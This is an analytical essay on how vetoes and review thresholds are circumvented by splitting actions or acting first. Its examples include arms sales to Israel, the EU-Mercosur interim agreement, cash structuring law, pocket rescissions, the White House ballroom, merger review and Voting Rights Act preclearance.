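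In March 2024 the Washington Post reported that officials had told members of Congress in a classified briefing about more than 100 separate sales to Israel since the war in Gaza began the previous October. Only two had become public. Both were above the thresholds for notifying Congress, and the administration had declared an emergency to skip the review period. Each of the others was too small to require notification, regardless of their combined value.

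Nobody has shown that officials split larger orders to keep them below the thresholds for notifying Congress. An army at war reorders ammunition and spare parts as it uses them, and small sales are normal in peacetime too. The State Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department had approved 4,221 below-threshold transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since January 2017, worth about $11.2 billion in total, or roughly $2.7 million each on average. On Israel, the department said it had followed the procedures Congress set, which appears to be true. Whether or not anyone planned it, members of Congress who would have wanted to debate the total had no occasion to do so.

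### The EU's agreement with Mercosur

The European Commission divided its agreement with Mercosur, a trade bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, by subject instead of size. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court* explains that the trade part is a separate interim agreement. It falls within the EU's exclusive powers, so it needs approval only from the Council, where national governments vote, and the European Parliament. The wider partnership agreement repeats the trade part in essentially the same terms but also covers political cooperation, and every national parliament must ratify it.

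The split also changed the voting rule in the Council, as Greens/EFA, a European Parliament group that opposes the deal, pointed out. Association agreements need unanimity, but a qualified majority can approve most trade agreements. On 9 January 2026 the Council approved the signing and provisional application of the interim agreement despite votes against it from France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland, any one of which could have blocked it under unanimity.

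Twelve days later the Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the arrangement was lawful, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026). The vote froze the Parliament's ratification, but the interim agreement took effect provisionally on 1 May without it. Poland sued and asked the Court to suspend the agreement. The Court's Vice-President refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable harm was likely, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). He said the decision's possible illegality could not by itself prove such harm, and he left its legality open. The Court's opinion may not come until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo UE-Mercosur, seis meses después* (2026).

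Trade is already adjusting. The EU's trade commissioner told the Parliament in November that exports to Mercosur had risen by 9 per cent in the first four months (Infobae, *Las exportaciones de la Unión Europea al Mercosur subieron un 9%*, 2026).

Whether this counts as circumvention depends on what the national parliaments were entitled to refuse. The Court decided in 2017 that the EU alone has power over most of what a modern trade agreement contains. On that view, national parliaments could vote on tariffs only because negotiators used to put them in the same treaty as other matters, and the Commission has undone a bundle, as Greenlight wanted Apple to do. The opponents' best answer is that governments had relied on the bundle. In 2018 the Council stated that the Mercosur agreement, then still being negotiated, would also need ratification by the member states.

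The split also leaves a national parliament with little to gain from refusing the wider agreement. According to the Court, the interim agreement lapses when the wider one enters into force. A parliament that blocks the wider agreement would apparently leave the trade terms in place and stop only the political cooperation, which few of the farmers protesting against the deal had complained about. Steptoe's *EU-Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement* (2026) expects the interim version to stay until the EU formally ratifies or rejects the full one.

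### Joining steps in tax law

Tax lawyers have worked hardest on the question of when several steps are really one, although a tax office has no veto over a company's plans. Under the step transaction doctrine, US courts may treat a series of transactions as a single transaction and tax it accordingly. The US Tax Court set out three tests in its 1987 decision in *Penrod v. Commissioner*, which Tax Notes reproduces:

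- **Binding commitment:** a legal obligation to take the later step already existed when the parties took the first.
- **End result:** the parties intended from the outset to reach the final outcome by way of these steps.
- **Interdependence:** the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

Vasquez (2008), in a memorandum for the US tax service, states that meeting any one of the tests is enough, and that the binding commitment test is the most restrictive. That test is also the easiest to predict and to evade, since a planner only has to leave the later step out of the contract.

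Two sales of restaurants to McDonald's show how much the outcome depends on the test. In both, franchise owners exchanged their companies for McDonald's shares and sold the shares within a year. The exchange could count as a tax-free reorganisation only if the owners kept a stake in the business. The first group had wanted cash and agreed to take shares only after McDonald's promised to include them in a planned public sale. The Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate steps because nothing obliged the owners to sell. An appeals court treated them as one transaction because the owners would never have accepted the merger without a way to sell.

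The second group was the Penrod family. The Tax Court accepted that they had meant to keep their shares, partly because they didn't ask for permission to sell at the first opportunity, so it treated the two steps as separate.

Timing is also evidence. Wood LLP, a tax law firm, notes that courts and the tax service have long considered how much time passes between steps. This gives an advantage to taxpayers who can wait longer.

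### Cash deposits

The test of intent is harshest in the crime of structuring. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is illegal to break up a transaction to avoid the report. The US Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned of the reporting rule, he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different local banks.

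In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the defendant admitted splitting his cash transactions to avoid the reports that banks had to file on those above $10,000. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this wasn't enough to convict him. The statute punished only wilful violations, so the government had to prove he knew that splitting the cash was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit. She also cited a nineteenth-century case about a stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court saw nothing wrong with paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

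Congress responded within the year. It deleted the word "wilfulness" from the offence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the purpose was to evade the report.

Enforcement then drifted away from the criminals the law was meant for. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined 278 investigations in which the source of the money could be determined. In 91 per cent the money was legal, and the owners were people like jewellers, restaurateurs and petrol station owners. Many may still have broken the law, which applies to legal money too. The clearer errors are the 54 cases in which owners gave reasonable explanations for their small deposits, most of which investigators apparently never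 checked. Although the law concerned the purpose of the deposits, agents generally seized money because of the deposit pattern, which was much easier to find, and asked questions later.

### Environmental review

The US National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study the effects of major actions before deciding on them. The act gives nobody a veto, but a developer who avoids a full study also avoids the delay and objections it brings. Courts therefore forbid segmentation, which means dividing one project into parts that each look harmless. Among other things, they consider whether each part would be useful by itself.

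In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that energy regulators had wrongly reviewed four upgrades to one gas pipeline separately, because the upgrades were connected and overlapped in time. In 2018 the court let the same regulators review upgrades to another pipeline separately, partly because the regulators had not been considering them at the same time. Spacing out applications can therefore help a pipeline company avoid a combined review.

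The protection became weaker in 2025. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, which dated from 1978 and told agencies to consider connected actions together, leaving the matter to each agency's own procedures and the courts. In May, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to study the effects of extra drilling and refining, because those were separate projects. It also told judges to defer to agencies on such questions.

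The ruling doesn't permit segmentation, since oil wells that other companies drill aren't part of the railway. But an agency now has much more freedom to decide where a project ends, including when the developer chose the boundary to suit itself.

European law is stricter about what lawyers there call salami-slicing. In 1999 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting peat extraction, forestry and land reclamation projects below certain sizes from environmental assessment. Small peat works had gradually destroyed valuable bogs, and Ireland didn't deny that none of the works had been assessed. In 2008, after Madrid had treated the rebuilding of its ring road as separate projects, the Court told Spanish judges to check whether the works should be assessed together because of their closeness, similarity and effects on one another.

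Neither ruling required proof that anyone meant to evade the directive. This was necessary to protect the Irish bogs, because the damage could come from many operators who had never coordinated.

### Serial acquisitions

Merger law relies more on fixed time periods. Under the EU's merger regulation, two or more deals between the same parties within two years count as one deal, made on the date of the last. The US rules on notifying mergers add a buyer's new shares in a company to those it already holds, however long ago it bought them, but generally combine purchases of assets from the same seller only if they fall within 180 days. Another US rule disregards any device that a party uses to avoid notification, so a buyer who deliberately waits 181 days between asset purchases may still have to notify.

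These rules do little about a buyer who acquires many small rivals from different owners. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas, alleging that together the purchases had let it raise prices. Under US merger guidelines issued that year, the authorities may examine such a series as a whole. Australia went further in January 2026, when its new merger regime began counting a buyer's purchases of similar businesses over the previous three years, even from different sellers.

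### What each test gets wrong

| Test | When the steps count as one | What it misses | Whom it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The proposer divided the change to stay below the threshold | Splitting that leaves no evidence of purpose, and steps that nobody coordinated | People with a harmless reason for small steps that look like evasion |
| Effect | Together, the steps are large or harmful enough | Harm that is hard to measure or to trace to a particular step | The last of several unrelated proposers, who has to answer for the others |
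| Fixed window | The same parties act again within a set time | Anybody patient enough to wait, or able to use a different party | Unrelated deals that happen to fall close together |

The six officials described at the start, who each moved a policy by 0.4 without talking to one another, are a hard case for two of these tests. A rule about intent would join none of their steps, except perhaps the last, and a window limited to one proposer's actions would miss them all. A rule that added up every change since the veto holder last consented would require her consent at the second step, when the total reached 0.8 and passed the threshold of 0.5. She would agree, because 0.8 is close to her ideal of 1. The rule would require her consent again at the fourth step, which would take the policy from 1.2 to 1.6, and she would refuse. The policy would end up at 1.2 instead of 2.4.

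The worse the consequences of treating several steps as one, the less error a test for doing so should tolerate. A shopkeeper can lose her savings under the structuring law, so the government should have to prove her purpose with more than a pattern of deposits. If a proposer only has to ask for consent, a mistake causes some delay, and it makes sense to use a running total that ignores motive. For arms sales, such a rule might require the president to notify Congress whenever a year's sales to one country passed the threshold for a single sale. It would have covered the sales to Israel without anyone having to prove why each was so small. It would also have covered the Saudi and Emirati transfers many times over, so Congress would have to set the annual threshold much higher than the present single-sale threshold, or members would receive more notices than they could read.

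## Acting first: the fait accompli

A proposer can also present the veto holder with a fait accompli by completing the whole change before she can refuse it. This works only if the change is harder to undo than it would have been to prevent. A developer who fells a protected oak the night before a hearing leaves the planners nothing to refuse. Putting up a sign that night would gain him little, because he could take it down in an hour if they objected.

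Suppose a veto holder loses 6 if an act stands and 10 if she undoes it. If the proposer had asked first, she would have refused and lost nothing. Once the act is complete, she leaves it in place because undoing it would be worse for her. She would do the same with any act that harmed her by less than 10. The loss from undoing an act therefore limits how much harm the proposer can impose on her, so he gains by making the act harder to undo. A builder can do this by pouring concrete faster.

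Someone who acts first doesn't have to be sure that the act will stand. If he gains 5 when it stands and loses 2 when the veto holder undoes it, he comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of its standing is above 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent.

### When she would undo it

The argument that this defeats a veto rests on four premises:

1. The proposer is able to act without her consent, whether or not the law allows it.
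2. Undoing the act costs more than the harm it does her.
3. She bears that cost herself.
4. She weighs only this one act, and not what he might do next.

If all four hold, she leaves the act in place, and a proposer who foresees this goes ahead.

A fait accompli is sometimes easy to undo. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills at once. Their managers had kept running them during the seizure, so returning them took little more than an order.

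A court can also make the proposer pay to restore the earlier position. The veto holder then has no reason to put up with a harm of 6, and the proposer has paid 10 for something worth 5 to him. This works only if someone is entitled to sue, the court moves quickly enough and restoration is possible, which it is not when a developer has felled a 300-year-old oak.

If the veto holder expects the proposer to try again, and undoing this act would deter the next one, she will accept a loss of 10 now to avoid a total harm of 12. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain lost 255 lives retaking a territory of about 1,800 people. Its government fought partly because it feared what other states would conclude if the seizure stood. The proposer also risks his reputation, since people he has tricked once will bargain with him more warily, though this matters less to an official about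 to leave office.

### Taking territory

A state has something close to a veto over its own territory, because international law forbids others to take it without consent. The political scientist Dan Altman compared two ways of getting round that veto: seizing the land, and threatening the owner until it hands the land over. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports his finding that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, while only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to give territory up.

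These counts include only successes, so without the number of failed attempts of each kind, they don't show that a seizure is more likely to work than a threat. They also leave out threats that governments made in private. Still, part of the reason for such a wide gap may be that a threat succeeds only if the victim does something humiliating, whereas a seizure succeeds if the victim does nothing.

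Altman (2026) finds in *Taking Territory*, a book based on 175 cases, that seizures have also become smaller. Before 1945, conquering states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, but now they more often take a small region and try to avoid a war. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, because the victim is less likely to fight over a small loss than a large one.

In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman advises defenders to concentrate on deterring and reversing seizures more than on physically blocking them. He often favours tripwires, which are small forces stationed where an attacker would have to fight them, like the Western allies' troops in West Berlin. Such a force could not hold the ground, but its loss would make it much harder for its government to do nothing. In the example, the tripwire raises the harm of leaving the act alone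 from 6 to more than 10. Altman concedes that sending the troops can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli.

### Presidents acting alone

US presidents can change policy with executive orders and other directives that need no vote. Moe and Howell, in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, argue that this power is important because the Constitution doesn't specify it. Its limits are open to dispute, and when a president acts first, others have to challenge the action.

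Acting first also reduces the number of votes a president needs. To pass his policy as a statute, he needs a majority in each house and usually 60 senators. If he imposes it by order, Congress has to pass a bill to remove it, and he can veto that bill. The votes of 34 senators or 146 representatives are then enough to sustain the veto and keep the policy.

Congress and the courts reverse few such acts. In *Power Without Persuasion* (2003), William Howell found that Congress seldom overturned an executive order by statute, and that presidents won more than four-fifths of the court cases over their orders. Congress may leave an order in place without consenting to it. A majority may object but fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, or may find that agencies and companies have already adapted to the order. Many orders are also too minor for anyone to fight over.

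Howell himself argues that presidents rarely issue an order when they know the other branches will reverse it. Low reversal rates are therefore compatible both with a Congress that can't stop the president and with one that he is careful not to provoke. Similarly, a low number of vetoes is weak evidence of how strong a veto is.

Scholars disagree about how often presidents act alone. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?*, Jon Rogowski finds that they do so quite often if tools other than executive orders are counted, especially when the other party controls Congress. Dino Christenson finds that significant orders are scarce, because Congress and the courts can turn the public against a president who overreaches. Both could be right if most unilateral acts are small.

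Congress can refuse to appropriate money without a two-thirds vote. *Presidential Directives* describes appropriations as almost the only way Congress can stop a president who exceeds his authority. In August 2025 the administration presented Congress with a fait accompli on appropriations themselves.

### The pocket rescission of August 2025

On 28 August 2025 President Trump made a pocket rescission of $4.9 billion in foreign aid, using the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which lets a president withhold money for 45 days after asking Congress to cancel it. The request covered 15 accounts, including $520.5 million in contributions to international organisations, and all the money would expire on 30 September.

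According to *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025), a letter from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, the 45 days would run until 23 October. The budget office began withholding the money on 29 August, and the Senate did not receive the request until 8 September. This timing reversed the default, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026), so that ignoring the request let the money expire instead of releasing it. Congress had accepted a similar reversal for military base closures, but had voted for that one in advance.

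The two sides read the same statute differently. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* defends the president by arguing that he was withholding the money only temporarily while Congress considered his request. The administration also cited a precedent. In a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Mark Paoletta, the budget office's general counsel, pointed to requests that President Carter sent in July 1977, two of which covered money that lapsed that September. But Carter sent both requests more than two months before the deadline, and in one case the 45 days ended before the money lapsed.

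The GAO answers that the Act requires the president to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. On the other reading, he could shorten the life of any appropriation by choosing when to propose cancelling it. The GAO's argument seems better, because a procedure that Congress created to control a president's refusals to spend would otherwise let him refuse without its agreement.

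The courts never settled the dispute. On 3 September a federal judge ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion in aid before it expired, including $4 billion covered by the president's request. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended the order for the $4 billion in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The majority thought the government would probably show that the 1974 Act barred the aid groups from suing in this way, and gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that no appeals court had yet ruled on the question (Howe 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*). The suspension was formally temporary, but the money expired four days later.

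Undoing the cancellation would then have required a new law, which Trump could veto. Democrats asked for a law extending the deadline for the lost aid, and also wanted to bar such requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Republican leaders rejected both ideas, according to a Politico report quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*.

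### The second attempt

On 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the next fiscal year, Trump cancelled another $810 million in the same way. The House had already announced that it would not return until November. He had faced no penalty the first time, so the second cancellation fits the argument about reputation.

Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, accused the budget office of holding the money back for months. If she is right, the fait accompli began well before the request. Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* quotes budget experts who say the Act requires a president to notify Congress as soon as he decides to withhold money. An agency that has delayed a grant programme since spring can't easily award the grants in the last week of September, even if a judge tells it to.

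The second cancellation mostly affected domestic programmes, so the Supreme Court's reasoning about foreign affairs applies less well to it. The GAO again called the tactic unlawful. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) describes suits by a group of states, by recipients of education grants and by housing organisations that stood to lose $56 million for advising home buyers and people facing foreclosure.

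The housing groups sued on 29 September. Hood-Nuño (2026), in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*, reports that Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline for their money the next day. She explained that she was not yet ready to decide the case but did not want the date to pass if the groups would lose the funds for good. The government objected that a court can't override a deadline set by Congress, even though the administration was using that deadline to avoid spending what Congress had told it to spend.

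Cobb's order kept only part of the harm reversible. By the end of November she had heard arguments but not yet ruled, and Public Radio East's *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (2026) reported that some North Carolina agencies had already cut staff, opening hours and services. If the agencies win, they will get the money, but they will already have spent months turning people away.

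Some of this spending might have been cancelled anyway. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that many senators agreed with some of the cuts. Congress had approved the $9 billion cancellation of July 2025, which the administration requested in time for a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) notes that this was the first such request to succeed since 1992. The tactic circumvents Congress's veto only over the programmes that Congress would have kept if Trump had asked in time, and nobody can now say which those were.

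Representative Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, has proposed making the budget office release money at least 90 days before it expires. Unlike a ban on late requests alone, his bill would also cover money that officials hold back without sending any request. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expects the Democrats who will lead the appropriations committees from January 2027 to insist on limits of some kind. They would still need 60 senators and Trump's signature, so their best chance is probably a rider on a bill he needs.

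### The East Wing

In late July 2025 the White House announced a 90,000-square-foot ballroom, and Trump said it would not interfere with the existing building. In late October workers began tearing down the East Wing to make room for it. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a private charity chartered by Congress, sued on 12 December, after the East Wing had been demolished.

The Trust relied partly on a federal law that forbids new structures on public grounds in Washington "without express authority of Congress". Judge Richard Leon agreed in April 2026 that the project was unlawful without that approval, but an appeals court suspended his decision a day later, according to *Trump ballroom construction allowed for now, US appeals court says* (2026). Leon's order would have stopped work above ground but allowed work on the military bunkers below to continue. In August a divided appeals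 panel upheld the order.

By then the government could tell the Supreme Court that the project was 65 per cent complete. News From The States' *US Supreme Court lets Trump move ahead* describes a concrete and steel frame that reached five storeys below ground and 70 feet above it. Crews of 250 were working 20 hours a day. The Trust's lawyers accused the White House of trying to "outrun the courts".

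On 31 August the Supreme Court let construction continue, by five votes to four. The majority thought the Trust probably lacked standing, since its only claimed injury was that one of its members would dislike the sight of the new building. The majority did not decide whether the project was legal. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, called the project likely unlawful, according to AP's *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump's $400 million ballroom*.

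The demolition may have weakened the Trust's position. Before October, it could have sued over the coming loss of a historic building, which is more concrete than distaste for a replacement. The five justices might have rejected that claim too, and the Trust had almost three months after the announcement to sue. But a plaintiff who has heard that the existing building is safe has little reason to hurry, and a judge might have dismissed an early suit as speculative.

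Congress has not voted on the ballroom, though the dissenters thought its consent was necessary. Its power over spending has given it less leverage than usual because the administration says private donors are paying, which critics dispute. Work continued after Senate Republicans dropped $1 billion for White House security from their immigration bill in June.

The case has returned to the lower courts. The government expects to finish the frame in November 2026, much of the façade by April 2027 and the whole building in August 2028. The Trust could still win, since the Supreme Court has ruled against some of Trump's main policies after fuller review (PBS, *Supreme Court chief justice allows work on Trump's $400M White House ballroom*). A judge would then have to either order the government to demolish a $400 million building or leave it up until Congress approves it. Members of Congress who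 would have voted against the ballroom in July 2025 might well vote to keep it.

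## Prior approval compared with later challenge

Under prior approval, or preclearance, a proposer must obtain consent before acting. Under later challenge, the proposer may act and anyone who objects has to sue. The usual weakness of later challenge is that the action can continue before the court rules. Crews kept building the White House ballroom, for example, while judges considered whether it needed Congress's consent. Some laws take a middle course, in which the proposer must give notice and wait, but the reviewer must go to court to stop the action.

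| | Prior approval | Notice and waiting period | Later challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Voting changes in some US states until 2013 | Large US mergers | Most lawsuits over new laws and executive orders |
| Who must move first | The proposer | The proposer gives notice, then the reviewer must sue | The objector |
| Who bears the delay | The proposer | The proposer, until the wait ends | The objector |
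| Who has to prove the case | The proposer | The reviewer | The objector |
| While the question is open | The old position continues | The old position continues until the wait ends | The new position applies unless a court suspends it |

### When prevention beats a penalty

The law can prevent an act, punish it whether or not it does harm, or wait for harm and make the person responsible pay. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, argues that the best choice depends on who knows more about the danger, whether a penalty would work, and what each method costs to run. A state that knows little about an act does better to wait, because harm is evidence of danger. Prevention is better when the person responsible can't be caught or couldn't pay.

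Suppose someone would gain 50 from an act that has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so he shouldn't do it. If he pays only when harm occurs, liability deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose. If the state fines him 100 for the act itself, the fine deters him if he has at least 50 to lose.

An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), compares a safety standard with liability for accidents. The regulator can't see each firm's circumstances, so he sets one standard for all of them. Liability lets firms use what they know, but it works less well if victims may not sue or firms can't pay in full. In a numerical example, liability does better when firms have $80,000 and face a 90 per cent chance of a suit, while the standard does better when they have $60,000 and the chance is 50 per cent. Using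 both is often best, with a lower standard than the regulator would set if there were no liability.

People who get round a public veto usually have much less at stake than these firms. Legislators who draw an unlawful electoral map, for example, don't compensate the voters. In Shavell's model they would count as having no assets to lose, and regulation alone is then the best policy. Shavell also judges an act only by whether it does more harm than good, whereas a veto holder may refuse something that would benefit everyone else. The case for requiring prior approval is therefore stronger here than it is for accidents.

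### Mergers before and after 1976

American companies used to be able to complete a merger and defend it afterward. El Paso Natural Gas bought a potential competitor, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, in 1957, and the government sued the same year. In 1964 the Supreme Court ordered a separation "without delay", but El Paso didn't complete it until 1974. Even when the government proved that a merger was unlawful, judges often declined to unwind it, according to the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

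The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait, usually for 30 days. One of the agencies can then demand more information, called a second request, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. After that, the companies may close the deal unless the agency persuades a judge to stop it, so the Act gives the government time to review a merger but no power to veto it.

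Few deals receive much scrutiny. In fiscal 2025, the agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7 per cent of 1,944 transactions and issued second requests in 41, or 2.1 per cent. They issued second requests in four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion.

The wait matters most when a buyer moves quickly. According to the FTC, the medical device maker Edwards completed its purchase of one developer of a heart valve treatment a day before it signed a deal to buy another, JenaValve. The FTC won an injunction against the JenaValve deal and Edwards gave it up, but Edwards already owned the first company.

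Companies that take control of a target early face fines of up to $53,088 a day. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after the buyers began running parts of the target's business before a $1.4 billion deal had closed. The payment was 0.4 per cent of the price, which may be less than an early start is worth.

### Illumina and Grail

The European Union has a stricter rule, the standstill duty, which bars companies from completing a merger under EU review until the Commission approves it. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe and the deal fell below the usual thresholds for review, but the Commission took the case on referrals from national authorities. It opened an in-depth investigation in July 2021, and Illumina closed the deal the next month without waiting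 for approval.

The Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate, prohibited the merger in September 2022 and later ordered Illumina to undo it. It also fined Illumina €432 million, the legal maximum of 10 per cent of turnover. According to Risk & Compliance's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition* (2023), a reprint of the Commission's announcement, Illumina had weighed a possible fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed. Willkie (2023) adds that, on the Commission's account, it had also considered the profits from closing early even if it later had to sell Grail. Because such fines are capped, a company can treat them as a cost of closing early.

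In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission should not have accepted the case, because the national authorities that referred it had no power to review the deal themselves. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine and the order to unwind the merger (Cuatrecasas, *Illumina/Grail case*). But Illumina had already spun Grail off that June, keeping only 14.5 per cent of it. It did so at a loss of billions of dollars, according to *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (Girardet, Saha and colleagues, 2024). Grail sued the Commission for damages in April 2026, according to *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal* (Crofts, 2026).

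The Commission wasn't the only cause of the sale. According to Fierce Biotech's *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize*, Illumina decided to divest after a US appeals court found substantial evidence for the FTC's objections, although the court vacated the FTC's order. Still, a wrongful refusal can be as hard to reverse as a wrongful merger. A duty to wait also needs clear limits, since companies can't reliably comply if they don't know whether it covers them.

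### Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act

In the early 1960s, southern officials who lost a lawsuit over one discriminatory voting rule could adopt another. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get approval from the attorney general or a federal court in Washington before making any change in voting, from a new map to a moved polling place. They had to show that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of discriminating by race. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1966, reasoning that Congress could take "the advantage of time and inertia" away from those who discriminated.

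The formula for Section 5 coverage originally included places that used a literacy test or similar device in 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered or voted in that year's presidential election. Congress later added data from 1968 and 1972 and extended the formula to places that gave large language minorities election materials only in English. By 2013 Section 5 covered nine whole states and parts of six others.

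In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula because it used decades-old facts to treat some states differently from others. Section 5 remains law, but without a formula it applies only where a judge orders supervision.

The justices disagreed over why the veto had come to be used so rarely. The attorney general objected to 14.2 per cent of proposed changes in the Act's first decade, but to only 0.16 per cent in the decade before Congress renewed Section 5 in 2006. Chief Justice John Roberts took the decline as a sign that conditions had improved. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought preclearance was still deterring discrimination, and compared ending it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet. The objection rate can't settle this because it leaves out changes that were never proposed for fear of an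 objection, just as a count of a president's vetoes leaves out bills that Congress dropped or altered to avoid one.

Texas's voter identification law went through both prior approval and later challenge. In 2012 federal judges refused to clear its requirement that voters show photo identification, so Texas couldn't enforce it. Within hours of *Shelby County*, the state announced that it would enforce the requirement. Opponents won at trial in October 2014, when the judge found that about 600,000 registered voters lacked the required identification, but higher courts let Texas use the law in that November's election. In 2016, three years after Texas began enforcing the law, an appeals court agreed that it had a discriminatory effect.

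The economist Desmond Ang measured the effect of preclearance in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019). He compared turnout before and after 1975 in places that the extended formula newly covered and in places it did not. Preclearance raised long-run turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points, mainly because more minority voters turned out. It also reduced support for Democrats, which Ang attributes to a backlash among racially conservative white voters. His method assumes that turnout would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the extension.

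Ending oversight does not necessarily reverse the gains from starting it. *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, by the political scientists Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White, found that *Shelby County* had not widened the turnout gap between Black and white voters, perhaps because campaigners responded by mobilising people. But researchers at the Brennan Center, which supports restoring preclearance, found in 2024 that the gap had grown faster in places Section 5 used to cover than elsewhere. Turnout is only a partial measure, because a district map can weaken a group's votes without keeping anyone from the polls.

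### Maps that arrive too late to stop

Without preclearance, opponents of a new map must win in court before the election to stop its use. US courts are reluctant to change the rules shortly before a vote, a principle named after *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), in which the Supreme Court warned that late orders can confuse voters. Officials also need time to print ballots, and candidates need to know where to run. But under this principle, an unlawful map can be used in an election if its opponents cannot prove their case in time.

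In January 2022 three federal judges found that Alabama's new congressional map probably diluted Black votes and ordered the state to draw another. The primary was four months away. The Supreme Court suspended the order by five votes to four, and Alabama used the map that November. In June 2023 the Court agreed with the three judges, but the representatives elected under the map served until January 2025.

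A legislature can also pass a law when little time remains to challenge it before an election. In August 2025 Texas redrew its congressional map mid-decade to gain up to five Republican seats. On 18 November two of three federal judges found that the state had probably sorted voters by race, and ordered it to use the old map. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 4 December, four days before the deadline for candidates to file. The majority doubted the judges' reading of the evidence and also faulted them for intervening in an active primary campaign. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that barring such intervention would let any state hold an election under an unlawful map. Texas used the new map in its March 2026 primaries.

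Suspending a court order can also keep an old map in use. That same month the Court suspended a New York judge's order to redraw a district centred on Staten Island, so the existing lines stayed in place for 2026.

The principle restrains judges but not legislatures, which makes late changes attractive. Congress could apply the same cut-off to both. If a map adopted less than a year before an election took effect only at the following election, opponents would have time to sue and the state would gain nothing by waiting.

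### The case against asking first

Prior review delays harmless proposals along with harmful ones. The 1,903 mergers that drew no second request in fiscal 2025 still had to go through the notification process. Companies can ask the agencies to end the wait early. The agencies granted 1,220 of these requests in 2017, a total of eight from 2022 to 2024, and 265 in 2025. How long companies wait therefore depends heavily on who runs the agencies. Akin (2026) reports that second-request investigations have also become shorter.

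Reviewers may come to favor the firms they know best. Many US states require hospitals to obtain a certificate of need before they expand, a rule meant to prevent wasteful building. Existing hospitals can oppose a rival's application, which gives them a way to keep newcomers out.

A reviewer can also demand something in return for consent. In the early 1990s the Justice Department twice rejected Georgia's congressional maps, and it approved one only after the state drew a third majority-Black district. The Supreme Court struck down that district in 1995 and held that Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act had not authorised the demand. In this case the veto holder made the threat, which had force because the state needed a map before its next election.

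Merger conditions raise the same problem. In 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy a rival on condition that the combined company not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. The FTC presented this as a protection against collusion. If the FTC would have approved the merger anyway, it used the review to obtain a concession that approval did not require. In another case, the FTC lost in court, but the companies had already sold part of a business in response to its suit. The agencies count this as a success, and it may have been one, but it also shows that a reviewer can obtain concessions without proving its case.

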